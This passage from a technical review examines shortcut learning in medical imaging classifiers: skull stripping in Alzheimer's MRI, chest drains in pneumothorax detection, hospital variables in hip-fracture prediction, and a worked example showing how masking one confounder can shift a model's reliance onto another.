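Tinauer and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the network trained on stripped grey scans with each of the others. The test uses only the scans that one network classifies correctly and the other doesn't, and checks whether the split is too lopsided to be chance. After correction for the number of tests, 120 of 600 comparisons of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity were significant. Only 13 of these involved the stripped black-and-white versions, and seven involved the 41.25% version with the skull. The other 100 involved the three remaining versions with the skull, whose average accuracy was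 9 to 19 points lower.

Few differences between the stripped versions were significant, but with only about 300 scans in each test set, this doesn't show that the versions are equally good. If two networks disagreed on 40 scans, and one was right on 25 of them and the other on 15, the first would be ahead by more than three percentage points, but the difference would not be significant even before correction. The test also treats scans as independent, although each person contributed five or six on average, so the significant results are less certain than they appear.

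The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to find which parts of the scans influenced the networks' output. The method traces the output back through the network and assigns each voxel a share of it. In stripped scans, the relevance was concentrated along the edge of the brain. The average relevance map for stripped grey scans correlated most closely with the map for stripped silhouettes (0.58). Its correlation with the maps for scans that included the skull was no higher than 0.23.

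Some of this similarity is expected because the method assigns no relevance to black voxels, so the relevance in any two stripped scans has to fall inside the brain. The cortex also lies along the edge of the brain and thins in Alzheimer's disease, so we can't tell from relevance there whether the network is using the cortex, the size of the brain or a flaw in the mask.

### The advantage disappears in Graz

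A test in the preprint's supplement used 759 scans from Graz, Austria, 358 from patients in a dementia registry and 401 from healthy people in a stroke-prevention study. Accuracy on grey scans with the skull was about the same as on ADNI, but on stripped grey scans it fell from 81.6% to 72.9%. The advantage of stripping shrank from 10.5 points to 0.6, which is well within the variation between training runs.

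Tinauer and colleagues looked for the reason by counting the non-black voxels in each scan. The counts were similar in ADNI and Graz before skull stripping but differed systematically afterwards, although the researchers had processed both collections in the same way. A network that had learned which brain sizes indicate Alzheimer's disease in ADNI would apply the wrong size limits to the Graz scans.

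This explanation is plausible but incomplete. With a threshold of 27.5%, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 51.9% even with the skull in place, so the black-and-white versions also transferred badly for some other reason. Part of the loss after stripping may be due to the cut-off between healthy and ill, since a uniform shift in brain size could push patients across the cut-off but still leave them ranked correctly. The study's AUCs can't be used to check this, because each one equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, as happens when an AUC is calculated from yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities.

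### Shrinkage or a faulty outline

Brain shrinkage is a real sign of Alzheimer's disease, so a network that measures the outline may be using a coarse but valid signal. An earlier study from the same group, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022), supports this. It gave a simple statistical model only the volumes of each person's whole brain, grey matter and ventricles. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 82.0%, compared with 82.1% for the study's best network on stripped scans. The volumes came from a program that did not use the networks' masks, so errors in those masks can't explain the simple model's accuracy.

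The outlines in the 2025 study are harder to interpret because the researchers had already warped each brain to the template. A perfect warp would give every brain the same outline, so any remaining differences could come from shrinkage the warp did not correct, from the warp itself or from the stripping program.

Mask errors could also reveal the diagnosis indirectly, if they vary with the scanner and so reveal the site. The researchers matched patients and healthy people on age and sex, but not on where they were scanned. In the pool of scans they drew from, one site had 40 scans, all of patients, and another had 80, all of healthy people.

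A first experiment could apply the same template-shaped mask to every scan, since the brains are already aligned. This would remove the skull without adding an individual outline. If accuracy stayed near 82%, the gain would come from removing the skull. If accuracy fell back towards 71%, the gain would come from the individual outline, though the experiment would not show whether that outline reflected shrinkage or error.

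The 2022 study proposes using artificial brains with adjustable shrinkage and tissue properties to check what a classifier uses, which could separate the effects of atrophy and segmentation error. An experimenter could make two copies of a simulated healthy brain, shrinking one by a known amount and weakening only the contrast at the edge of the other. Both copies would then go through the skull-stripping program and the trained network. If the predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease rose only for the shrunken brain, the network would be responding to atrophy. If it rose for the low-contrast copy, and the program had drawn the outline in a different place, the network would be responding to segmentation error. Applying the original outline to the low-contrast copy would check that the network wasn't reacting to the contrast itself.

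Even if the brain's outline were a valid signal, it would have limited clinical value because brains also shrink in other dementias. According to the 2022 study, telling types of dementia apart matters more to doctors than separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people.

### Two readings of a higher score

Mashhadi and Marinescu (2025), in *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection*, found a similar gain but drew the opposite conclusion. They also trained on ADNI, but used a larger, two-dimensional network. Removing the skull raised balanced accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0% for MRI and from 82.0% to 85.8% for PET, which images the activity of a radioactive tracer. They concluded that the skull contributes noise and irrelevant features, and that removing it makes the model focus on the brain.

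Their comparison can't distinguish this from the explanation that the mask adds a cue, because both predict a higher internal score. They did not test the outline separately. They applied their combined models to two external collections, but did not compare stripped and unstripped scans there. The 3.8-point MRI gain is also not much larger than the 2.9-point margin they report for the MRI classifier across five data splits.

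The two explanations are compatible, since a mask can both remove distracting tissue and add an informative edge. But a higher internal score after masking is not evidence that a shortcut has gone. Removing a useful shortcut normally lowers that score, so a rise is a reason to check what the mask has made easier to learn. Tinauer and colleagues would have had good reason to prefer the stripped scans if they had seen only the ADNI results.

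### Guiding a network without cutting the scan

The 2022 study also tried to keep a network's attention on the brain without stripping the scan. The network receives the whole head, and training uses a brain mask only to calculate an extra term in the loss:

`E = L_prediction - R_inside`

R_inside is the total relevance of the voxels inside the brain, which the researchers recalculated throughout training. The relevance of a whole scan adds up to a fixed amount, so increasing it inside the brain reduces it outside. If the total is 1 and 0.4 of it lies in the brain, moving another 0.5 inside lowers E by 0.5, provided the prediction gets no worse. This term discourages the use of anything outside the brain, while Rieger and colleagues' penalty targeted a single artefact, skin patches. Unlike skull stripping, it adds no artificial edge to the scan.

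Tinauer and colleagues tested the method on 264 scans of 128 Alzheimer's patients and 378 scans of 290 healthy people. The table gives balanced accuracy (%) for three ways of aligning the scans. Linear alignment moves the whole head into position, while non-linear alignment also warps it locally.

| Alignment | With skull | Stripped | With skull, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
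| Linear | 74.3 | 79.5 | 86.2 |
| Non-linear | 77.6 | 82.1 | 83.5 |

Guided networks scored highest each time, 1.4 to 6.7 points above networks given stripped scans, with standard deviations of about 3 to 6 points across the five splits. The relevance maps differed more clearly than the scores. Maps for ordinary networks mostly highlighted the scalp in whole scans and the brain's edge in stripped ones, while those for guided networks highlighted deep tissue beside the ventricles. The researchers suggest that the guided networks may have detected enlarged ventricles, white matter damage or iron deposits there.

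Training rewarded the network for producing such maps, so they aren't independent evidence that it doesn't use the skull. An experimenter could test this by editing a scan to put one person's skull around another person's brain and seeing whether the prediction changes. The method also can't remove spurious cues inside the brain, such as scanner noise. All the scans came from one machine, and the researchers chose among their networks using the same held-out scans on which they report accuracy, so accuracy would probably be lower at another hospital.

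## Chest drains and hip fractures, where the confounder is balanced or compared

Masks and relevance penalties work only when a confounder is confined to a part of the image that a model can safely ignore, and some confounders are not. A drain for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) often lies across the lung, close to the escaped air that reveals the collapse, so covering the tube can also cover the evidence. Other confounders have no specific location in the image. When a doctor marks an X-ray order as urgent, the mark appears only in the hospital's records, but it may affect which scanner is used and how the patient lies, and these influence the whole image. Researchers who study such confounders usually leave the images unaltered and either compare a model's performance on patients with and without the confounder, or select and weight patients so that the confounder no longer predicts the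 diagnosis.

### Treated and untreated lungs

The best-known comparison is in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14 and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

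Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. The overall score therefore mostly measures performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, while an untreated collapse can be fatal. They call this hidden stratification, where a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which the model may do much worse.

They also report a precision of 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without, but that comparison can exaggerate the difference in performance. Suppose a network detects three-quarters of 160 patients with drains and three-quarters of 40 without, and raises 20 false alarms. If the same false alarms count against both groups, its precision is 120/140, or 0.86, with drains and 30/50, or 0.60, without, although it detects both groups equally well. The AUC does not depend on group size, so it is the better measure here.

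A gap in AUC doesn't prove that the network responds to the tube, because treated patients may differ in other ways, such as the size of their lung collapse. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* grouped patients by collapse size and found that CheXNet, a well-known network for chest X-rays, did poorly on untreated lungs in every group. Its performance improved notably as the share of patients with drains rose. Collapse size is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though a portable scanner or another tube could still contribute.

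Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested on both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. Each test compared 300 images of collapsed lungs with 300 images that showed neither a collapse nor a drain. The table gives average AUCs for networks trained on 24,000 images.

| Collapsed lungs in the test | CheXpert | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
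| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

At the new hospital, the AUC fell by 0.036 for treated patients and 0.112 for untreated ones, so the gap nearly doubled. One would expect this if drains look much the same everywhere but what the networks learned about the disease transfers less well. An external test with mostly treated patients would have hidden most of the loss. More training data of the same kind narrowed the gap on CheXpert only a little, from 0.104 with 4,000 images to 0.080 with 24,000.

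### The patients without a collapsed lung

CLIP-type models are more recent and learn from radiologists' reports as well as images. They are trained so that an X-ray and a matching description produce similar lists of numbers. Such a model can then classify an X-ray without further training, based on whether the image's numbers are closer to those for "Chest Pneumothorax" or "Chest No Findings". In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models on ChestX-ray14 images with and without drains.

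They found the clearest differences in the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how precision changes as a model detects more of the patients who are ill. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of positives, so the researchers adjusted it:

`adjusted AUPRC = 1 - log(AUPRC) / log(share of positives)`

Random scores now give 0 and perfect scores give 1, whatever the share. Five of the six models scored higher on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. The abstract reports this gap for all six, but the results section excludes CXR-CLIP. That model had an AUC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little performance to lose.

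All six models were also poorly calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a 70% probability of disease, about 70% of them have it. Three of the six, including MedCLIP, gave nearly everybody a probability close to 50%. Two of these three still ranked patients reasonably well, so the problem didn't show in their AUCs.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) kept MedCLIP's image network fixed and trained small classifiers on its outputs. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. It was still poorly calibrated and overconfident in both groups.

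The gap of 0.028 looks like a great improvement on Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' 0.17, but the two may not measure the same thing, because the result also depends on whether the negatives have drains. A model that responded only to drains would score as follows:

| Negatives in the comparison | Collapsed lungs with a drain | Collapsed lungs without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| None has a drain | 1.0 | 0.5 |
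| Same drain status as the positives | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used the first design, in which reliance on drains produces a gap. Pedersen and colleagues used the second, which also sorts the negatives by drain status. In that design, even a model that relied entirely on drains would show no gap if the labels were correct. The missing comparison is between untreated collapsed lungs and images that show a drain but no collapse. A model that uses drains as a sign of collapse should do badly on it.

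The second design also needs drain labels for the negatives, and these are doubtful. NEATX, a set of hand-made annotations, covers only patients with pneumothorax, so Sourget and colleagues trained a network on it to label everyone else. Pedersen and colleagues reused the network's labels. They inspected five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the network also labelled 46% of the test images without pneumothorax as containing a drain. That seems high, even though doctors use drains for other conditions.

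Either kind of labelling error can create a gap in AUC between the groups. If half the negatives labelled as having a drain had none, the model that responds only to drains would have an AUC of 0.75 in the drain group instead of 0.5. If a tenth of the negatives labelled as having no drain did have one, its AUC in the other group would be 0.45. The size of the gap would then depend on the labelling errors as much as on the model.

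Even the share of treated patients is uncertain. By Pedersen and colleagues' figures, 63% of the collapsed lungs in their ChestX-ray14 test set had drains, not 80%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues may have used different images, but their own scores also fit a lower share. If they calculated both subgroup AUCs against the same negatives, the overall AUC must be the average of the two, weighted by group size. A share of 80% would then give 0.91, but they reported 0.87, which matches a share of about 60%.

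Pedersen and colleagues also attached classifiers to 16 intermediate points in the network and measured their confidence, meaning how far their predicted probabilities were from 50%. For collapsed lungs, confidence rose sharply from the 13th point onwards. The researchers consider this consistent with a localised shortcut such as a drain, because earlier work had found that artificial coloured squares, which are also localised, affected the later layers. A collapsed lung is localised too, so the rise could equally come from the network recognising the disease.

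Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, included in-image annotations in a detector's training to improve accuracy and reduce confounding bias. An ordinary label records only that the image shows a collapsed lung, which a network can often predict from the drain. If an annotation also marks where the disease is visible, a network that responds only to the drain can no longer satisfy the whole training objective. However, an expert has to draw these annotations. A drain close to the marked area may still help the network find it, so testing on untreated patients remains necessary.

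### Giving the rare pairs more weight

Rebalancing also changes the training, but without an outline of the disease. Instead of repeating images from small groups, a team can multiply each image's loss by a weight:

`w = P(Y) * P(A) / P(Y, A)`

Y is the diagnosis and A is the attribute, here the presence of a drain. P(Y) and P(A) are the shares of images with that diagnosis and that attribute, and P(Y, A) is the share with both. The numerator is how common the pair would be if diagnosis and drain were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it is in the data. The weight is therefore below 1 for pairs that occur more often than they would if unrelated, and above 1 for those that occur less often.

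Suppose a team has 1,000 X-rays. Half show a collapsed lung and half show a drain, so the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every pair.

| Pair | Images | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse, drain | 400 | 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625 | 250 |
| Collapse, no drain | 100 | 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 | 250 |
| No collapse, drain | 100 | 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 | 250 |
| No collapse, no drain | 400 | 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625 | 250 |

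Before weighting, 80% of patients with a drain have a collapsed lung. A model that uses only drains does best by predicting a 0.8 probability of collapse for those patients and 0.2 for the others. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that predicts 0.5 for everyone. After weighting, drains are equally common in patients with and without a collapsed lung, so a model that uses only drains can't achieve a lower loss than one that predicts 0.5 for everyone.

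The method fails if a pair is absent from the data. If no healthy patient has a drain, P(Y, A) is zero for that pair, and there is no image to weight. Suppose the 500 negatives all lack drains, while 400 of the 500 positives still have them. The formula reduces those 400 patients to a weighted total of 200, but they all have a collapsed lung, so a drain remains a certain sign of disease. The hospitals in the opening example lacked two pairs, and the skin archive had no malignant lesions with patches.

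If a pair is present but rare, a few images determine much of what the model learns. With 495 images in each common group and five in each rare one, the weights are about 0.5 and 50. One wrongly labelled image in a rare group then counts as much as 99 images in a common one. A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted images would give an average of the same precision:

`n = (sum of weights)^2 / (sum of squared weights)`

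The 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to about 640 unweighted ones in the original example, and to about 40 in the more extreme one. A large network may also memorise the ten rare images. Their loss is then close to zero, so multiplying it by a large weight has little effect.

Wrong drain labels also make the weighting less effective. If a random tenth of the drain labels in the original example were wrong, the team would calculate weights of about 0.68 and 1.92. After weighting, 64% of patients with a collapsed lung would have a drain, compared with 36% of those without a collapsed lung. The model could still use this weaker correlation.

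### Twenty things in a hip X-ray

Matching balances a dataset by choosing which patients to include. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used it to find out what a fracture detector was relying on, in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. Of their 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, 3% showed a fracture. A network trained on everyday photographs turned each image into a list of numbers, and simple statistical models made predictions from a compressed version of the list.

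Besides fracture, the researchers tried to predict five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about the hospital's process, such as the department, technician, scanner and date. All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUC was 0.78 for fracture, compared with 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer and 0.79 for whether the order was marked as a priority.

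Hospital variables predicted fractures better than the images did. A model given only the variables known when the X-ray was taken had an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it. Staff had responded to signs of a fracture before the X-ray, and the records included their decisions.

To test how much the image model depended on such information, Badgeley and colleagues kept the 207 fractures in the test set but changed the images without fractures used for comparison. They matched each fracture with the remaining fracture-free image whose patient was most similar, as measured by Gower's method. This method scores each variable from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible), then averages the scores. For example, two patients who were imaged on the same scanner (0), differ in age by a tenth of the full range (0.1) and differ in whether they had fallen (1) would be about 0.37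 apart.

| Matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last AUC is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). In the preprint of the study, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) also count the model's errors. The model detected about three-quarters of the fractures in every version, as expected, because the fractures were the same. Its false alarms rose from 49 of 209 images with random comparison patients to 128 of 204 with fully matched ones. It was evidently flagging people whose age, symptoms and route through the hospital resembled those of fracture patients.

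Matching on age or body mass removes real risk factors as well as differences in hospital routine, so some fall in the AUC doesn't indicate a fault in the model. But a model that could recognise broken bone should still beat chance when everything else is equal. This model probably had little opportunity to learn that, because its images were reduced to 299 by 299 pixels, the 2,048 numbers representing each image were compressed to ten, and the training set contained only 572 fractures. The fracture labels also came from software that processed clinical notes, and errors in those labels would push the AUC towards 0.5.

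A second model, built by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, had an AUC of 0.99 on the same test with both random and matched comparison patients. It cropped each X-ray to the hip joint and processed that area at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so this is the most encouraging result for cropping in this section. However, the crop was only one of many differences from the first model. Gale and colleagues had twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12%, better labels and patients from emergency departments only. The Adelaide records also contained fewer variables to match on, and these were less strongly associated with fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the model detected 90% of subtle fractures, compared with 98% of fractures overall.

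A model that relies on patient variables can mislead a doctor even if those variables are valid evidence. A doctor who knows that a patient is 85 and has just fallen may treat the model's output as additional evidence, although the model has already inferred much of this from the image. Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a formula that combines the model's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The formula had an AUC of 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model trained on the image and the patient's details together.

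### Balancing the test and balancing the training

Badgeley and colleagues matched only the test patients, and they used the same model in every row of their table. A balanced test set shows how much a model relies on the balanced variables, but it doesn't reduce that reliance. It also doesn't predict the model's score at a hospital where those variables still accompany fractures. At Mount Sinai, that score was 0.78. To reduce the reliance, a team has to balance the training set and then check the result on a balanced test set.

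*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) compared balanced and unbalanced training directly. Its main dataset contained 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one hospital. Like Badgeley and colleagues, Jabbour's team first checked what a network could recognise from the image. The AUC was 0.96 for sex, 0.97 for a pacemaker and 0.91 for a body mass index of 30 or more. For age it was only 0.72 in their own patients, but 0.90 and 0.95 in two much larger public collections.

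Next they selected training patients so that an attribute coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. In one version, everybody with heart failure was over a certain age and everybody without it was younger. They trained a second network on a similar-sized set in which the attribute and the diagnosis were unrelated, and tested both networks on patients in whom they were also unrelated. The table shows the AUCs when the attribute was sex. The diagnosis was heart failure in the researchers' own data and pneumonia in the public collections.

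| Collection | Balanced training | Skewed training |
|---|---|---|
| Own hospital | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Balanced training also gave higher scores for age, body mass index, race, marital status and type of insurance, although the difference for age in the hospital's own patients could easily be due to chance. The exception was pacemakers, where the skew did no measurable harm, but only 9% of the patients had one and the margins of error were wide.

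This is good evidence that balancing can prevent a shortcut, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The skew was complete, so it probably did more harm than the skew in an ordinary hospital collection would. The researchers also had patients with every combination of attribute and diagnosis, so they could build a balanced set, which a team with only the skewed data could not have done. Every test used hospitals that had also supplied training data, so the results don't show how much balancing would help at a new hospital.

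Jabbour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a difference in image processing. They blurred some images slightly more than others, using filters with standard deviations such as 0.4 and 0.5, and matched the amount of blur to the heart failure diagnosis. The AUC was 0.82 when blur and diagnosis were unrelated in the training set, and between 0.51 and 0.62 when they coincided. Both versions of the training set contained the same patients, so differences between patients can't explain the drop. Cropping could not have removed the blur because it covered the whole image.

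### Features borrowed from another diagnosis

Jabbour and colleagues proposed an alternative for teams with too few patients in some groups to resample. They trained the whole network on the two public collections and then on pneumonia in their own patients, where the attribute did not predict the diagnosis. They then kept every layer fixed except the last, which combines 1,024 numbers into one prediction, and trained that layer on the skewed heart failure data. The method is meant to teach the network useful signs, such as fluid in the lungs, before it encounters the skew, and the last layer alone should have limited ability to learn a new shortcut.

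The table gives AUCs for heart failure on the balanced test. The first column is for a network pretrained on everyday photographs, with all layers then trained on the skewed data. For the networks in the other two columns, only the last layer was trained on the skewed data.

| Skewed attribute | Whole network | Last layer, after public X-rays | Last layer, after public X-rays and pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
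| Age | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Most of the gain appeared even without the pneumonia step. Some of it may come from the earlier training alone, since networks trained on a few hundred X-rays do better if they have first learned from many thousands of others. With only 111 test patients, the differences between the last two columns are also uncertain.

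The best transfer model still used the shortcut. Sex and heart failure were unrelated in the test set, so the scores of a model that ignored sex should have predicted sex no better than chance. The best transfer model's scores predicted it with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.92 for the fully trained network. In the blur experiment, the method matched balanced training only for the blur that was hardest to detect. For the two blurs that were easier to detect, it reached 0.74 and 0.69, compared with 0.82 for balanced training.

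The method also needs a second diagnosis that shares signs with the first and has little or no correlation with the attribute. When the researchers made blur coincide with pneumonia too, the method lost most of its advantage for the two blurs that were easier to detect. A team therefore still needs balanced data, though the data can be for a different disease, and the team has to know which attribute to check.

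### Only what somebody wrote down

All these methods depend on records. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only attributes for which they had data. They also balanced those attributes one at a time, whereas a real collection may contain several correlations at once. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that methods such as Group DRO also need records to define their groups. According to Badgeley and colleagues, the largest public X-ray collections lacked both scanner settings and information about the hospital's process.

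Comparing subgroups has the same limitation. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) observes that dividing test images by recorded attributes cannot expose failures caused by image-signal properties that clinical logs don't contain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drains because a radiologist could see them in the missed cases, but nobody could have noticed a slight difference in blur that way.

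Balancing a recorded variable sometimes balances an unrecorded one by accident. When Badgeley and colleagues matched patients on symptoms as well as age and sex, patients scanned on the two most-used scanners had equal odds of fracture, although the team had not yet matched on scanner. They suspect that staff send patients with different symptoms to different machines. A team can't count on this, and a partial match can be misleading. If Mount Sinai had recorded only age and sex, the matched test would have given an AUC of 0.76, almost the same as the unmatched test, and the detector would have seemed to recognise fractures.

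## Why correlations that nobody has identified survive the repair

Masking removes only the information in the masked region. Any other feature that predicts the label in the training data still does so afterwards, and training favours whichever features lower the loss most. If an unidentified feature predicts the label better than the signs of disease do, the repaired model will rely on it. The same applies after rebalancing the data on a recorded confounder.

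### A sign, a marker and a trace

Suppose every X-ray in a collection has three features, each of which points towards disease or away from it. A real sign in the lungs matches the label in 80% of the images. A corner marker that the team knows about matches it in 95%, and a faint trace of the scanner that nobody has noticed matches it in 90%. Half the patients have the disease. Among patients with the same diagnosis the three features are independent, so an X-ray with a misleading marker is no more likely than any other to have a misleading trace.

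The best classifier weights each feature by the log odds that it is right:

`w = ln(p / (1 - p))`

The weights are 1.39 for the sign, 2.94 for the marker and 2.20 for the trace. The classifier adds a feature's weight if the feature points to disease, subtracts it otherwise, and predicts disease if the total is positive. Even the marker weighs less than the other two together (3.58), so any two features outvote the third and the classifier takes a majority vote. It is correct whenever at least two features are right:

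| Features that are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.684 |
| Marker and trace only | 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.171 |
| Sign and marker only | 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.076 |
| Sign and trace only | 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.036 |

These add up to an internal accuracy of 96.7%.

The team now masks the marker in every image and retrains. The sign and the trace keep their weights of 1.39 and 2.20. Because the trace has the larger weight, the classifier always predicts what the trace indicates, and its accuracy is 90%. The sign changes only the classifier's confidence. The predicted probability of disease is 97% if both features point to disease and 69% if only the trace does.

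This classifier learned nothing new about the trace. Before the repair, the marker and the sign together could outweigh a misleading trace, and masking removed the marker's contribution. A real network may change more than this, because fainter cues that the marker had made unnecessary would now help reduce the training loss. The trace alone would lower the average cross-entropy from 0.69, the loss for guessing, to 0.33, whereas the sign alone would lower it only to 0.50.

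What masking does at a new hospital depends on a feature the team doesn't know exists:

| Accuracy | No repair | Marker masked | Marker and trace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 96.7% | 90% | 80% |
| New hospital, only the marker is random | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| New hospital, marker and trace are random | 65% | 50% | 80% |

In the last row, the marker and the trace are both right for a quarter of the patients and both wrong for another quarter. They disagree for the remaining half, so the unrepaired model's answer depends on the sign, which is right 80% of the time. The unrepaired model therefore scores 25% + 40% = 65%. The masked model relies on the trace, which is random in this row, and scores 50%. In the middle row, the marker is right for half the patients. For them, the unrepaired model fails only if the sign and the trace are both wrong, so it scores 98%. For the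 other half, it succeeds only if the sign and the trace are both right, so it scores 72%. Its average is 85%.

Masking changes the answer only for patients whose trace disagrees with both other features. Where the marker and the trace are random, 20% of patients lose a correct answer because the trace is wrong and the other two features are right, while 5% gain one because the reverse is true. Where the trace still works, 4% lose a correct answer and 9% gain one.

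At the hospital where the marker and the trace are both random, masking raises the AUC from 0.61 to 0.65 even though accuracy falls by 15 points. The masked model ranks patients by the trace first and the sign second. In half of all positive–negative pairs, the two patients have the same trace, so the sign determines their order and the AUC is 0.80. In the other half, the trace determines the order and the AUC is 0.50, which gives an average of 0.65. Before masking, the sign can influence the order in only three-eighths of the pairs, those in which the two patients have the same marker and the same trace (a quarter) or the marker and the trace favour different patients (an eighth). The AUC is 0.80 in those pairs and 0.50 in the rest, or 0.61 overall. A team could therefore call the same repair a success or a failure, depending on which score it reports.

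### When removing one shortcut is enough

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a general version of this result for linear models with independent features. Of the shortcuts that remain, some point the right way for a given group of patients and others mislead. The model classifies the group correctly if the weight of the true sign plus the weights of the helpful shortcuts is greater than the total weight of the misleading ones. Removing another shortcut therefore never lowers accuracy for the worst-off group, but it can lower accuracy for other groups.

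Both effects occur in the example. The worst-off patients have a clear sign of disease but a misleading marker and a misleading trace, and the model misclassifies all of them both before and after masking. For patients with a clear sign where only the trace is misleading, masking changes the model's classifications from all correct to all wrong.

By the same rule, a partial repair is sufficient when the true sign outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together. If the scanner trace agreed with the label in only 70% of images, its weight would be 0.85, less than the sign's 1.39. Once the marker was masked, the sign would determine the prediction, and accuracy would be 80% at every hospital. But weak traces can add up. Three traces that each agree with the label 65% of the time weigh 0.62 apiece, or 1.86 together, enough to outweigh the sign when all three point to the wrong label. Bissoto and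 colleagues suspected something similar when none of their seven skin artefacts was strong enough alone to explain the networks' behaviour.

The same mask can therefore work on one collection and fail on another, depending on how strong the real sign is compared with everything the mask leaves. Medical signs are often faint, which makes a mask less likely to work. Alavi's paper is a preprint, and AI tools helped draft the proofs, but simulations of the linear model agreed closely with them.

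### Several shortcuts in everyday photographs

Researchers can't easily see one shortcut replace another in medical images, because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in them. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by constructing photographs with two known shortcuts.

In UrbanCars, a network learns to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture has a car in the middle, a city or country background, and an object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of training pictures, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of pictures, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%. The paper's supplement gives 4,000 training pictures per class, so both cues mislead in about ten pictures per class.

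Li and colleagues measure a network's reliance on a cue by the gap in accuracy between ordinary pictures and those where only that cue is unusual. They report that even methods designed to combat shortcuts can shift reliance from the background to the object, which narrows one gap and widens the other. Alavi ran one such method, Just Train Twice, on the same collection. It trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the pictures the first got wrong. The background gap closed, but the object gap widened to 16.4 points. Accuracy in the worst group still rose from 20% to 71%, so the method was useful overall even though it made one group's position worse.

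Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted in ImageNet, one of the most heavily studied image collections in computer vision. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and the researchers think these pictures came from carton factories. When they added a similar watermark to all the validation photographs, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

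One of the tested networks had trained on pictures repainted in other textures, a known way to stop networks from relying on texture. The watermark raised this network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the standard network. This is weak evidence that suppressing texture increased reliance on the watermark. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the difference comes to six photographs. The watermark also lowered this network's accuracy across all classes by less than the standard network's, 17.3 points compared with 26.7.

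Alavi's own experiments give clearer evidence. One used photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. The background matched the class in 95% of training pictures and a watermark matched it in 90%, the same strengths as the marker and the trace in the example. Replacing the backgrounds at random during training raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on pictures where only the watermark did not match the class from 97.3% to 93.5%. This drop was small because birds are easy to recognise, so the network could rely on the bird itself.

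In another experiment, the true feature was weak. Networks had to tell cats from dogs in tiny pictures to which Alavi had added eight artificial cues, such as a coloured patch, a tint and a border. Without the cues, they could reach an accuracy of only about 73%. Alavi then removed the link between four of the cues and the label, which made the networks more vulnerable to the other four. On pictures where only those four could mislead, accuracy fell by an average of 42 points. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such pictures and improved in none.

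### Traces that cover the whole image

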